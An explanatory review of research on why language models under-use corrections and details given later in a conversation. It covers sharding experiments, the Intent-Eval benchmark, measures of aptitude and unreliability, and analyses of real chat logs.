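# Why language models under-use corrections given later in a conversation, and whether early prompts dominate

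## Later corrections in a conversation: what is claimed and how it is measured

Large language models often do worse on a task when its details, corrections or test results arrive over several messages than when they all arrive in one. In one example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, how much remains of Greta's $2,400 paycheck after she puts half into retirement savings and spends 20% on her car. Partway through the conversation, the user proposes 21% for the car and then confirms the change, so the right answer is $696. The model's final answer still lists the car payment as 20%, or $480, and gives the remainder as $720.

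The case comes from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). As in most experiments in this field, software played the user. The study looked at problems that a model had solved when the conversation ran without the change. Both percentages were in the conversation when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its answer, and the user's confirming message ("Authorize that adjustment") repeated neither.

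### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. Between turns the model keeps no running memory of the chat. Each time the user writes, the chat software sends the model the whole transcript again, and the model's own earlier replies are part of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, write the input for a new reply as

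H = {s, i₀, m₀, i₁, m₁, …, iₖ₋₁, mₖ₋₁, iₖ}

where s is the developer's standing instructions, each i is a user message and each m is a reply from the model. This is the context: all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. By the user's fifth message it holds four of the model's own replies, which are often longer than anything the user wrote.

The companies' instructions to programmers describe the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless", so developers send the full history with every request. OpenAI likewise treats each request as independent and has developers append the model's past output to the next input. Anthropic also lets developers write Claude's earlier replies themselves, so researchers can delete or rewrite those replies, leave the user's messages alone and see what changes. Both companies can store the conversation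 on their side (Anthropic's version is still in beta), but that mostly saves developers from resending it, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input. Caching reuses computations on the unchanged part of a transcript, and according to slides from UT Austin, the old text stays fully available to the model.

One exception occurs when a chat nears the maximum length a model can take. The software may then summarise the chat and continue from the summary, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls compaction. A correction is kept only if the summary includes it. Another exception involves some models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. With certain OpenAI models, the developer can choose to pass that reasoning on to later turns too.

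A chat does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that govern how the model turns input into output. Krishnamurthy (2026) explains in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that the weights stay fixed while the model generates text, and that providers update them centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. A correction can therefore act only as more text in the context, alongside the text it corrects.

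The model uses that text through a mechanism called attention. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. It repeats this in each layer. Attention does not erase "20%" when "21%" appears later in the conversation.

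### Four things a later message can carry

The word "correction" covers messages that ask quite different things of a model.

A later message may supply a **missing detail**. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete problems into pieces revealed one per turn, which they call sharding. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. This request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks details needed for a correct answer. The numbers follow in later turns and don't contradict anything the user has said, so the model only has to combine them, unless it has already filled the gaps with guesses.

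With a **changed requirement**, something the user said earlier stops being true. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, give the example of a user who wants a restaurant in New York and then says Brooklyn. They treat a move to a new task, such as booking the restaurant once the model has found it, as a separate case. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, describe such changes as edits to a set of goals G: the user can add a goal, delete one, or replace goal g with g′, so that

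Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Removing the old goal is the awkward part, because it is still in the transcript, along with anything the model worked out from it. In Greta's case, the model has to stop using the $480 as well as the 20%.

A bare **verdict** ("no, that's wrong") carries much less information. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) imagine an assistant that hears "not before 6 p.m." and searches for flights before 6 p.m. Several questions later, it proposes a flight and the user rejects it. The rejection rules out that flight but does not show which of the assistant's earlier interpretations was wrong. The assistant will have to ask again if it discards a correct interpretation, and its next proposal will also fail if it keeps the wrong one.

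**Diagnostic evidence** narrows the search for an error without changing the requirement. For example, a failing test might show that a function returned 8 when it should have returned 6. This identifies one failure in the model's solution, but the model still has to infer the cause.

Real messages often mix these kinds. For example, "No, I said 21%" is both a verdict and a restated requirement. Still, a model that easily merges five facts may be poor at finding a bug in its own code, so an experiment on one kind of message is weak evidence about the others.

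### Three claims under one label

"Early-prompt dominance" is the claim that the opening exchange affects the outcome more than later messages do. It is not an established technical term, and it combines three claims that need different evidence.

The easiest claim to check is that most successes come on the first attempt. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) up to two retries after a failed submission. Over 4,875 runs with each model, the first submission passed 59.69% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 68.53% with GLM-5.3, and most of the runs that went to a retry never passed. The claim is true on those tasks, but it would also be true of a model that used feedback perfectly. If a model solved 90 of 100 tasks on the first attempt and fixed the other ten as soon as it saw a test report, 90% of its successes would still come on the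 first attempt. There is also a selection effect, because the tasks left after a first attempt tend to be harder.

A different claim is that the first message outweighs later ones. Testing this requires changing only where the information appears, for example by putting the same detail in the first message of one conversation and the fourth message of another. Counting successes by attempt does not do this. In the models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025, answers relied on the first and last turns and neglected the middle, so the pattern was not simply a bias towards the start.

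Another claim is that the model's own first answer outweighs later messages. The natural test is to keep every user message and delete or replace the model's replies. A rougher measure is how often a model repeats its answer when challenged. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a Claude model that had got an answerable question wrong repeated the same wrong answer in 57 to 59% of cases after the user questioned it, and the GPT and Phi models did so more often. This is consistent with the claim, but the models may also have repeated their answers because they had no better ones.

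The last two claims are hard to distinguish in ordinary chats because the first message and the first answer appear together. Greta's 20% was in an early user message, and the model may well have repeated it in its replies, so both claims predict $720. Removing the replies would help distinguish them, since the error should persist if the user's early message is responsible but mostly disappear if the model's own text is.

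### The measures

The **single-turn baseline** is the score on the same task when all the information comes in one message. If the user changed something during the conversation, that message has to give the final version of the task. For the paycheck problem, it would use 21% from the start. On the 103 math problems in that study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 92% of the changed versions when each was given in a single message and 69% when the change came up during a conversation.

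Those 23 points don't measure the effect of the correction alone, because the same model fell from 95% to 65% in conversations with no change. The gap to the baseline reflects everything that differs between one message and many, so researchers add further controls. Laban and colleagues put the separate pieces into one message as a bulleted list to test whether the rewording caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of length alone by giving the final requirements in the opening message and then padding the conversation with neutral confirmations.

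Two rates are the main measures for feedback on failed attempts. **First-attempt success** is the share of tasks the model solves before any feedback. **Conditional recovery** is the share of initially failed tasks that it solves after feedback. A single final score combines the two. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) uses both rates on 26 C++ programming tasks, with four runs of each, and calculates recovery by dividing the new successes in the second round of tests by the failures in the first. A round in that paper can include several requests to the model, so the "first attempt" may span more than one reply and ends with the first test report.

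The measured benefit of retries depends heavily on the denominator. In *EvoLink-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 62.87% of its first submissions when it ran inside a program called DeepSeek Harness, and retries added 11.49 percentage points. Retries therefore recovered about 31% of the runs that had failed at first, which were 37.13% of the total.

Comparing recovery between models is even riskier. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) followed 733 failed first responses through up to two revisions and calculated each model's recovery rate from that model's own failures. A strong model fails mostly on hard cases, so it can have a lower recovery rate than a weaker model even if it uses feedback just as well.

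A second try can also succeed without help from feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve faulty answers, once with feedback and once without it. On naturalistic examples, where the flaws were not deliberately planted, a large model resolved 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. Feedback therefore added 19 points for the large model and 27 for the small one. Feedback can also make a retry less successful. In tests on robot-control code, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that having the model reflect on its failure before retrying rescued 56.0% of failed programs, while a fresh attempt without feedback rescued 70.6%.

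Studies report losses either in percentage points or as relative drops, and readers often confuse the two. Laban and colleagues give rounded averages that fall from 90% to 65%, which is a loss of 25 percentage points or a relative drop of 28% (25/90). Their paper's best-known figure, 39%, differs from both because it averages the relative drops of individual models and tasks, and a small loss from a low starting score can be a large percentage.

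Measuring a drop in percentage points or as a share of the starting score can reverse the ranking of which model lost more. Tack and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 on math problems, where it fell from 99.0% in a single turn to 80.5% in a conversation with changing requests, a drop of 18.5 points, or 18.7% of its starting score. Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 5% on a search task, which is only 12 points but 70.6% of its starting score. Both measures are valid, but either is hard to interpret without the starting score.

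### Three candidate explanations

Measuring the shortfall does not explain it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out several suspects for models' resistance to feedback, among them the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, and still ended without a definitive mechanism. Three explanations now compete:

- Models build on their own earlier answers whether or not those answers still hold, a tendency that Chen, Zhang and colleagues call contextual inertia.
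- Old values in the context get in the way of recalling the new ones, which psychologists studying human memory call proactive interference.
- Models are able to combine information from several messages, but their training, which leans heavily on complete requests in a single message, has not taught them to do it reliably.

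## When the details of a task arrive over several messages

The simplest case to study is a conversation in which the user adds details but never takes anything back. Laban and colleagues designed the best-known experiment of this kind, which they released in May 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Several later studies reuse its design.

### How the experiment works

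The researchers split problems from existing benchmarks (standard test sets) into pieces called shards. Each shard contains one element of the problem, and the first always states the overall goal. The snowball problem has five shards: how long Jay needs, the snowball fight with his sister, how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

The answer is five hours, because he makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 of them melt, leaving 12. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours (60 ÷ 20) and then have to drop that answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed the splits. The researchers checked and edited them by hand, which took about three hours per 100 problems.

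GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, simulates the user. It has all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it lightly. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can answer that he makes 20 snowballs an hour.

GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and extracts the answer from any attempt for scoring. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that these helpers made mistakes in fewer than 5% of them, and that the mistakes hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

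The tested model is not told that the details will come in stages. Adding a warning to its system prompt raised scores by only about 1%.

A conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out, and the model gets credit for its best attempt. This favours the conversations over the single-turn baseline, because a problem in five shards allows up to five attempts and a lucky early guess counts as a success.

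The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software services, solving grade-school math problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 problems. They ran each model ten times on each problem in each of three conditions, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

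FULL is the single-turn baseline, and SHARDED gives the details of the task over several messages. CONCAT controls for rewording by putting all the shards in one bulleted message. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording can explain only a small part of the loss in SHARDED. Rewording matters somewhat more for weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept between 86% and 92% of their FULL scores in CONCAT.

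### Losing ability and losing consistency

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same problem can go well in one run and badly in the next. The ten runs let the researchers ask whether a model had lost the ability to solve a problem or had become erratic. From the scores S₁ to S_N of N runs on one problem, each between 0 and 100, they calculate

average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

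aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

and then average each measure over all the problems.

Suppose a model summarises the same documents ten times and scores 60 every time. Its average performance and aptitude are both 60, and its unreliability is 0. Now suppose it solves a math problem in six runs out of ten, which gives six scores of 100 and four of 0. Its average is again 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

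Across the 15 models, average performance fell by 39% from FULL to SHARDED. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the SHARDED conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same problem differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lost consistency rather than capability.

That conclusion depends partly on the measures. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, and on those a problem's aptitude stays at 100 as long as at least two of the ten runs succeed. If a model goes from solving a problem every time to solving it three times in ten, the whole decline counts as unreliability and none of it as lost aptitude. Knowing that the models could often reach the right answer in conversation is still useful, but the abstract's phrase "a minor loss in aptitude" sounds milder than what a user who gets one run experiences.

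### What made the drop larger or smaller

Every model scored lower on every task when the details arrived over several messages, and stronger models did not keep a larger share of their single-turn performance. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%, although this comparison favors Llama because its single-turn scores were lower to begin with. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

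The task made more difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions but from 95.4 to 33.3 on calls to software services. The average drop of 39% is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. Laban and colleagues link the losses partly to models answering too early and at too much length.

Splitting a request into five shards may seem unnatural, so the researchers took 31 problems and split each into one to eight pieces. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent as soon as there were two pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

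Laban and colleagues infer that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. Judging by the GPT-4o figures, it does seem to matter, though less than the first split. The researchers also point out that all 31 problems were complex enough to split into eight pieces, while a typical problem in the main experiment splits into three to five. Splitting a simple request in two may therefore do less harm.

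Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Lowering it from 1 to 0 made single-turn answers far more consistent, with GPT-4o's unreliability on FULL problems falling from 17.8 to 2.8. It helped much less in conversations, where unreliability stayed at about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini even with the temperature of both the model and the simulated user set to 0. Some randomness remains at temperature 0 in practice, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

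Scores did not drop over several turns in translation, a task that can be done in separate parts. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten-sentence German documents, two sentences per turn, and asked each time for an English translation of everything so far. On a measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it received the whole document at once and 40.9 when it received it over several turns. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1.

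The models could translate each pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the entire answer. So spreading a task over several turns is not harmful in itself. The overlap measure may miss problems that span the whole document, such as inconsistent wording, so the result is more reliable for individual sentences than for the full text.

### What happens when the user says everything again

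If scattering the details through the conversation causes the trouble, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating them on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In SNOWBALL, each message adds a new shard and repeats all the earlier ones. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual, and if the model has not solved the problem by the end, a final message tells it that its answers were wrong, lists every shard and asks it to try again.

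| Condition | How the details arrive | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Original problem in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | All shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| RECAP | One shard per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| SHARDED | One shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |

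Both methods helped, but neither came close to the single-turn scores. RECAP is more informative because its last message contains everything a CONCAT message does. GPT-4o had failed on about 41% of the problems by the end of the sharded conversations. After the final restatement, it solved about 43% of those.

Starting a new chat would have fixed more of the failures. When GPT-4o received all the shards in one message with no earlier conversation, it failed on 9.1% of problems. Even if it had also failed every one of those in conversation, restarting would have fixed about 78% of the conversational failures.

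Something in the earlier conversation must therefore have kept GPT-4o from using the complete list of facts it was given. RECAP does not isolate the cause, because the transcript contained both the user's scattered messages and the model's own wrong answers, and the final message also said that those answers were wrong.

When a conversation has gone wrong, the practical advice is to open a new chat and put every requirement in the first message. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into the new chat. The CONCAT scores support restarting, but they support this shortcut less strongly, because the CONCAT lists held only the user's facts, while the model's summary could include its own wrong guesses. Users should check the summary before pasting it.

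### Tests on models from 2026

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, but the effect has not gone away. In the study that included Greta's paycheck, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 30 points even when the user changed nothing.

Tack and colleagues tested nine models in July 2026, including GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their main conversations add two details, revise two others and switch to a new task twice, which makes them more demanding than sharding. Even so, some models' scores on a benchmark of real software bugs fell only slightly or not at all: GPT 5.5 went from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%.

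That test had only 50 problems, so two points equal one bug. DeepSeek V3.2 could also make 200 tool calls per turn, while most models could make 100. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero in the conversations, at least in GPT 5.1's case because it used up its calls, mostly on searching through the code.

In a further experiment on math problems, Tack and colleagues varied the number of added details separately from the other changes. The accuracy of GPT 5.5, GPT 5.1, GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 fell steadily as the number of details rose. This is the closest result to a sharding test of GPT 5.5.

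In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, a much larger study from September 2026, Handa and Azad applied the original design to a new kind of task. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, using 750 questions whose answers require several facts. For instance, one clue describes a show as the creation of whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, so the system first has to find out who that is. They ran ten models with seven search methods and without search, for a total of 1.5 million conversations.

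They scored answers by their overlap with the correct words, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without search, the average fell from 23.0 with the full question to 19.0 in conversation, a relative drop of 17%. With search, the average fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points when it searched with only the latest message.

Only Google's Gemma 4 31B did nearly as well in conversation as with full questions. It lost 0.7 points on average, although its answers varied almost twice as much from run to run. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma with full questions but was level with it in conversation. A ranking by single-turn scores would not have shown these losses.

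The smaller average loss is more likely due to the task than to improvements in models since 2025. The ten models include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which Laban and colleagues also tested. In this task, the answer is often just a name or a date, and the model can use a new clue to narrow it down without rewriting a program or a long summary.

The study also complicates the earlier finding about rewording. Without search, the models lost 2.5 points when the question became a list of clues in one message, and another 1.5 when the clues came one at a time. With BM25, a keyword search method, they lost 11.7 points from the rewording alone, because the search found fewer of the right passages. They regained 5.2 points when the clues were spread over several turns, since each turn set off a new search. A gap between FULL and SHARDED can therefore come from the rewording as well as from a failure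 to follow the conversation, and researchers need a CONCAT condition to distinguish the two.

Some of the loss did come from the models. Handa and Azad compared cases in which the search found every necessary passage both when the question was asked in full and over the course of the conversation. The models still scored 11.6 points lower in the conversations. Unreliability again rose, by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

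Restating the clues closed the gap completely for search methods that first use a language model to pick out the names and keywords in a query, but only partly for the others. Restating had not fully worked in the 2025 experiment, where it could help only the model. Here it also gave the search engine a better query.

A newer benchmark, *ToolTurns* (2026), tests assistants that answer requests by calling outside services. Every model succeeded less often on each of two follow-up requests than on the first. This is weaker evidence, because the follow-ups are different requests and may be harder. Measuring how much the conversation lowered success would require testing the same request in a single message.

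The size of the drop also depends on training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's score through training from 44.7% to 71.7% on problems split across several messages. Neither Tack and colleagues nor Handa and Azad tested models released in the last months of 2026, so their figures may not apply to those models.

### Do people talk like the simulated users?

In all of these experiments, software wrote or selected the user's messages. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark from November, criticises earlier work for fixing the course of the conversation before the tested model has replied, since real users react to what they read. The best of the nine models tested on it passed 59.59% of the tests.

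The criticism applies to only part of the design by Laban and colleagues. Their simulated user chooses each shard based on the model's last reply, and the transcript contains the tested model's own answers. However, the content of the shards is fixed. The simulated user can reveal the next fact, but it cannot object that an answer of three hours ignores Jay's melting snowballs.

Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are artificial and think real ones probably go worse. Their simulated user never gives up or misunderstands a term, and it always supplies every necessary fact eventually. The scoring is also generous. These are fair points, but the simulated user never objects either, whereas a real person who notices a mistake can point it out, which would make real conversations go better. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

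Logs of real conversations can show whether people give details in stages. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, found that underspecified requests are common in public chat logs. Laban and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman in which annotators who were given complete problems to put to a chatbot passed on the whole problem only 34% of the time.

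Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, traced how requests grow over 8,133 real conversations with more than one user message. Of these, 670 came from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research dataset. The method uses simple word rules to detect nine kinds of content in the user's messages, such as a budget, a location or a correction. If Dₜ is the set of kinds found in message t, the request so far is

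Sₜ = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ

and two sets describe how the last message, number T, relates to the earlier ones:

H = S_T₋₁ \ D_T (kinds that came up earlier but not in the last message)

A = D_T \ S_T₋₁ (kinds that come up for the first time in the last message)

For example, a user asks for a light laptop for travel, then sets a limit of $900, then rejects one suggestion and asks which of the others is better. The budget belongs to H, because the last message depends on it without repeating it. In the real conversations, H was not empty in 50.3% of the commercial cases and 44.8% of the PRISM cases, while A was not empty in 17.9% and 19.3%. People often rely on a model to remember what they said earlier, and their last message fairly often brings up something new.

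Users rarely reveal a request as gradually as the snowball problem does, though. Among conversations where a later message added a new kind of detail, the second message was the first to do so in 57.5% of the commercial cases and 58.7% of the PRISM cases. Only 11.0% of all the commercial conversations and 7.1% of all the PRISM conversations had more than one such later message. The true figures are higher, because the word rules miss a good deal and don't count a second detail of the same kind. Still, a problem split into two pieces looks closer to ordinary use than one split into five or eight. This makes the two-message result the most relevant part of the 2025 experiment, but it rests on 31 complex problems and two models that are now old.

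Tannenbaum did not test any model's answers, and the transcripts cannot show why a user gave a detail late. The user may have forgotten it at first or thought of it only after reading a reply.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations held on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Most requests were loosely worded, and the most common rating on a six-point scale of precision was 2.

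Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. In 18.8% of those cases the main source was an underspecified request, and in another 42.0% an underspecified request led the model to misread what the user wanted. Missing details therefore played a part in about 30% of all the conversations. Sharding is designed to reproduce the way vague requests lead to wrong assumptions, which is evidently common outside the laboratory.

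Real users, unlike the simulated ones, can also try to repair a misunderstanding directly, for instance by correcting the output or supplying more information. They did so in 49.7% of the conversations with friction, and the outcome was productive in 61.8% of those cases. This seems to conflict with the claim by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". The two findings can both be true, because "productive" means only that the difficulty led to progress or a better understanding. The final answer may still have been wrong, or worse than a complete first message would have produced.

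These percentages are also less exact than they look, because Claude assigned the labels. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the outside researchers saw only totals for each category, and a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories without anyone noticing. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from a public set of chats. The first versions matched human labels 56% of the time, and the researchers revised them until they matched on all ten. Ten conversations is a small sample, and Anthropic notes that the public chats are more casual than typical use of Claude.

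Few users visibly started over, which is the remedy that the experiments support best. Users did so within the same chat in only 0.8% of the conversations with friction, and that would leave the old transcript in the context. The analysis could not detect people who gave up on a conversation and opened a new one.

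## When a user changes, withdraws or clarifies a request

Sharding only adds to what the user has said. When the user replaces a detail, the model also has to disregard the old one, which is still in the context.

### One proposal, accepted or rejected

Chen and colleagues, whose study produced the example of Greta's paycheck, built a benchmark called Intent-Eval to test this. They took 414 tasks from the set that Laban and colleagues had split into shards: 103 math problems, 100 programming tasks, 107 database queries and 104 requests to call software tools. For each task, they chose one requirement and wrote an alternative to it.

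In one of the math problems, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and onions cost $1.50 a pound, so the chef spends 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. With 2 bags, the cost would be $150. The user asks how much the chef spent, says there were 4 bags, and later gives the weight and the price. In between, the conversation goes one of four ways.

| Condition | What the user does after mentioning the 4 bags | Right answer | Average accuracy over several turns | Average accuracy in one message |
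|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Carries on with the remaining details | $300 | 55.43 | 91.73 |
| Neutral | Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.00 | – |
| Revised | Proposes 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.88 | 85.11 |
| Retained | Proposes 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.37 | 84.21 |

The proposal reads "the chef bought 2 bags of onions. Does this alternative make sense?" The user's next message is either "Let it change as proposed" or "Ignore that revision", and neither repeats a number. Only the model's last reply is scored, which is stricter than the original sharding experiment, where one correct attempt at any point in the conversation was enough.

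The averages cover eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the loss, 36 points, comes from spreading the task over several turns. Compared with the plain conversation, two questions that change nothing add 4.4 points to the loss, an accepted change adds 5.6 and a rejected change adds 8.1.

Simply sticking to the first message would not produce that order. A model that always kept the first value would answer $300 whatever came later, so it would be right whenever the user rejected the proposal and wrong whenever the user accepted it. These models lost more accuracy when the first value remained correct. The revised tasks were not easier to begin with, since the models scored 90.85 on them when they were stated directly in one message, slightly below their score on the originals.

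The gap between acceptance and rejection is only 2.5 points, though, and it varies by model. Six of the eight did worse after a rejection. Qwen3-8B did about 14 points worse, while a model listed as 3.7-Flash did about 14 points better, mostly because it scored 94 on programming tasks after a rejection and 44 after an acceptance. Those two cancel out, and the other six have an average gap of about 3 points. This is some evidence against the idea that models stick to the first message, but it doesn't establish that rejections are always harder.

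The last column of the table may be more informative, because the proposal and the decision were in the same message as the task, with no earlier conversation. Scores still fell by 7.5 points when the proposal was rejected, and when it was accepted they were 5.7 points lower than when the revised task was stated directly. These losses are about as large as the ones in conversation, so the model's own earlier replies cannot be the whole cause. These models evidently have difficulty working out which of two values applies, even within a paragraph. However, the proposal came at the very end of the message, where it may have carried extra weight.

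### What the wrong answers contain

Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model had solved in the plain conversation but failed after a proposal. They added two smaller models, for a total of ten, and searched each wrong reply for the value that no longer applied. The rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 wrong replies after a rejection (59.63%), and the old value appeared in 201 of 649 after an acceptance (30.97%).

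One failure resembles Greta's case. Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then said the revision did not work. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, meaning that the model treats something the user only mentioned as something the user wants. The figures fit that description better after rejections than after acceptances, where more than two thirds of the wrong replies did not contain the old value. Even the 59.63% probably overstates the confusion, because the search covered explanations and code comments and so would also count a reply that mentioned the rejected value only to say that it no longer applied. Some tasks would also change from right to wrong in any second run.

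Repeating the rejection gives stronger evidence. In a test on four open models of up to 26 billion parameters, the user proposed and rejected up to four different values for the same requirement. The original value stayed correct throughout, so a model could have ignored the proposals without losing accuracy. Accuracy instead fell from 47.6% to 32.2% after the first rejected proposal and to 26.8% after the fourth. Four neutral questions lowered it only to 39.5%.

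### Scores that look too much alike

The 36-point loss from spreading a task over several turns is much less certain than the differences between the four conversations. The loss averages about 12 points in programming, 29 in math, 49 in tool calls and 53 in database queries, and the database scores look odd. When the whole task came in one message, seven of the eight models scored between 86% and 99% on database queries. In the plain conversation, the same seven scored between 36% and 43%, and five of them solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Those five include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B, and models that differ so much in ability would not usually score within one task of each other.

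This suggests that something in the construction limits the scores. For instance, if a shard leaves out which columns the user wants, every model may write a sensible query that returns the wrong table. Intent-Eval has no CONCAT condition, which would test for this by putting all the shards in one message. Human reviewers found that 98.6% of the simulated user's messages conveyed the content of their shard, but that check does not show whether the shards together contain everything in the original task.

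However, in the 2025 experiment that supplied the tasks, rewording lowered performance only slightly on average. Gemma 4 also rose from 42% to 64% on the plain database conversations after Chen and colleagues trained it with their method, Intent-OPSD, so the limit is not absolute. Some of the tasks it had failed were therefore solvable, although training may also have taught it the form of answer that the scoring expects. Comparing the failures task by task would help, because if the five models failed the same 60 or so tasks, the tasks would be the more likely cause.

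The results for tool calls are similarly odd. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest conversational score of all eight models on tool calls, at 55.77%, but the lowest in the other three areas. The weakest model is unlikely to be the best at following a conversation.

The results for programming were very different. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% in one message to 93% in conversation, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 98% to 95%, and 3.7-Flash stayed at 99%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models more robust in this area. However, they tested only a slight change, in which the user proposed a new name for the function, such as `intersperse_revised` for `intersperse`, without changing what it had to do.

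The effect of neutral questions is also uneven. More than half of the 4.4-point average loss comes from three models on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 88% to 58% when the user asked two questions about the function's name, but stayed at 88% when the user changed the name. No general account of how models track requests predicts this difference, so the average is weak evidence that harmless discussion lowers scores.

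### Correcting a request that was complete

A user can also start with a complete request that contains mistakes, then correct them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues simulated this in a setting called MT-Refine. GPT-4o altered key conditions of a math problem, and the first message gave the whole problem with those false values. Each later message supplied a true value. A comparison setting, MT-Add, gave the true details one at a time, as in sharding. The researchers later combined the two by giving false details one at a time and correcting them either all at the end or straight after each detail.

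The table gives the share of problems solved by models without special training, averaged over eight runs.

| Model | True details added one by one | Complete but false request, then corrections | False details one by one, then all corrections | Each false detail corrected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.470 | 0.585 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.493 | 0.603 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.638 | 0.669 | – | – |
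| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 0.772 | 0.814 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mixed settings | – | – | 0.476 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mixed settings | – | – | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507), mixed settings | – | – | 0.574 | 0.615 |

All four models handled corrections to a complete request better than true details that arrived in pieces. On average, scores fell about 10% from single-turn levels with corrections and more than 20% with added details. When a model had eight tries at the last reply and needed only one success, the declines shrank to about 2% and less than 7%, so the models could usually still produce the right answer.

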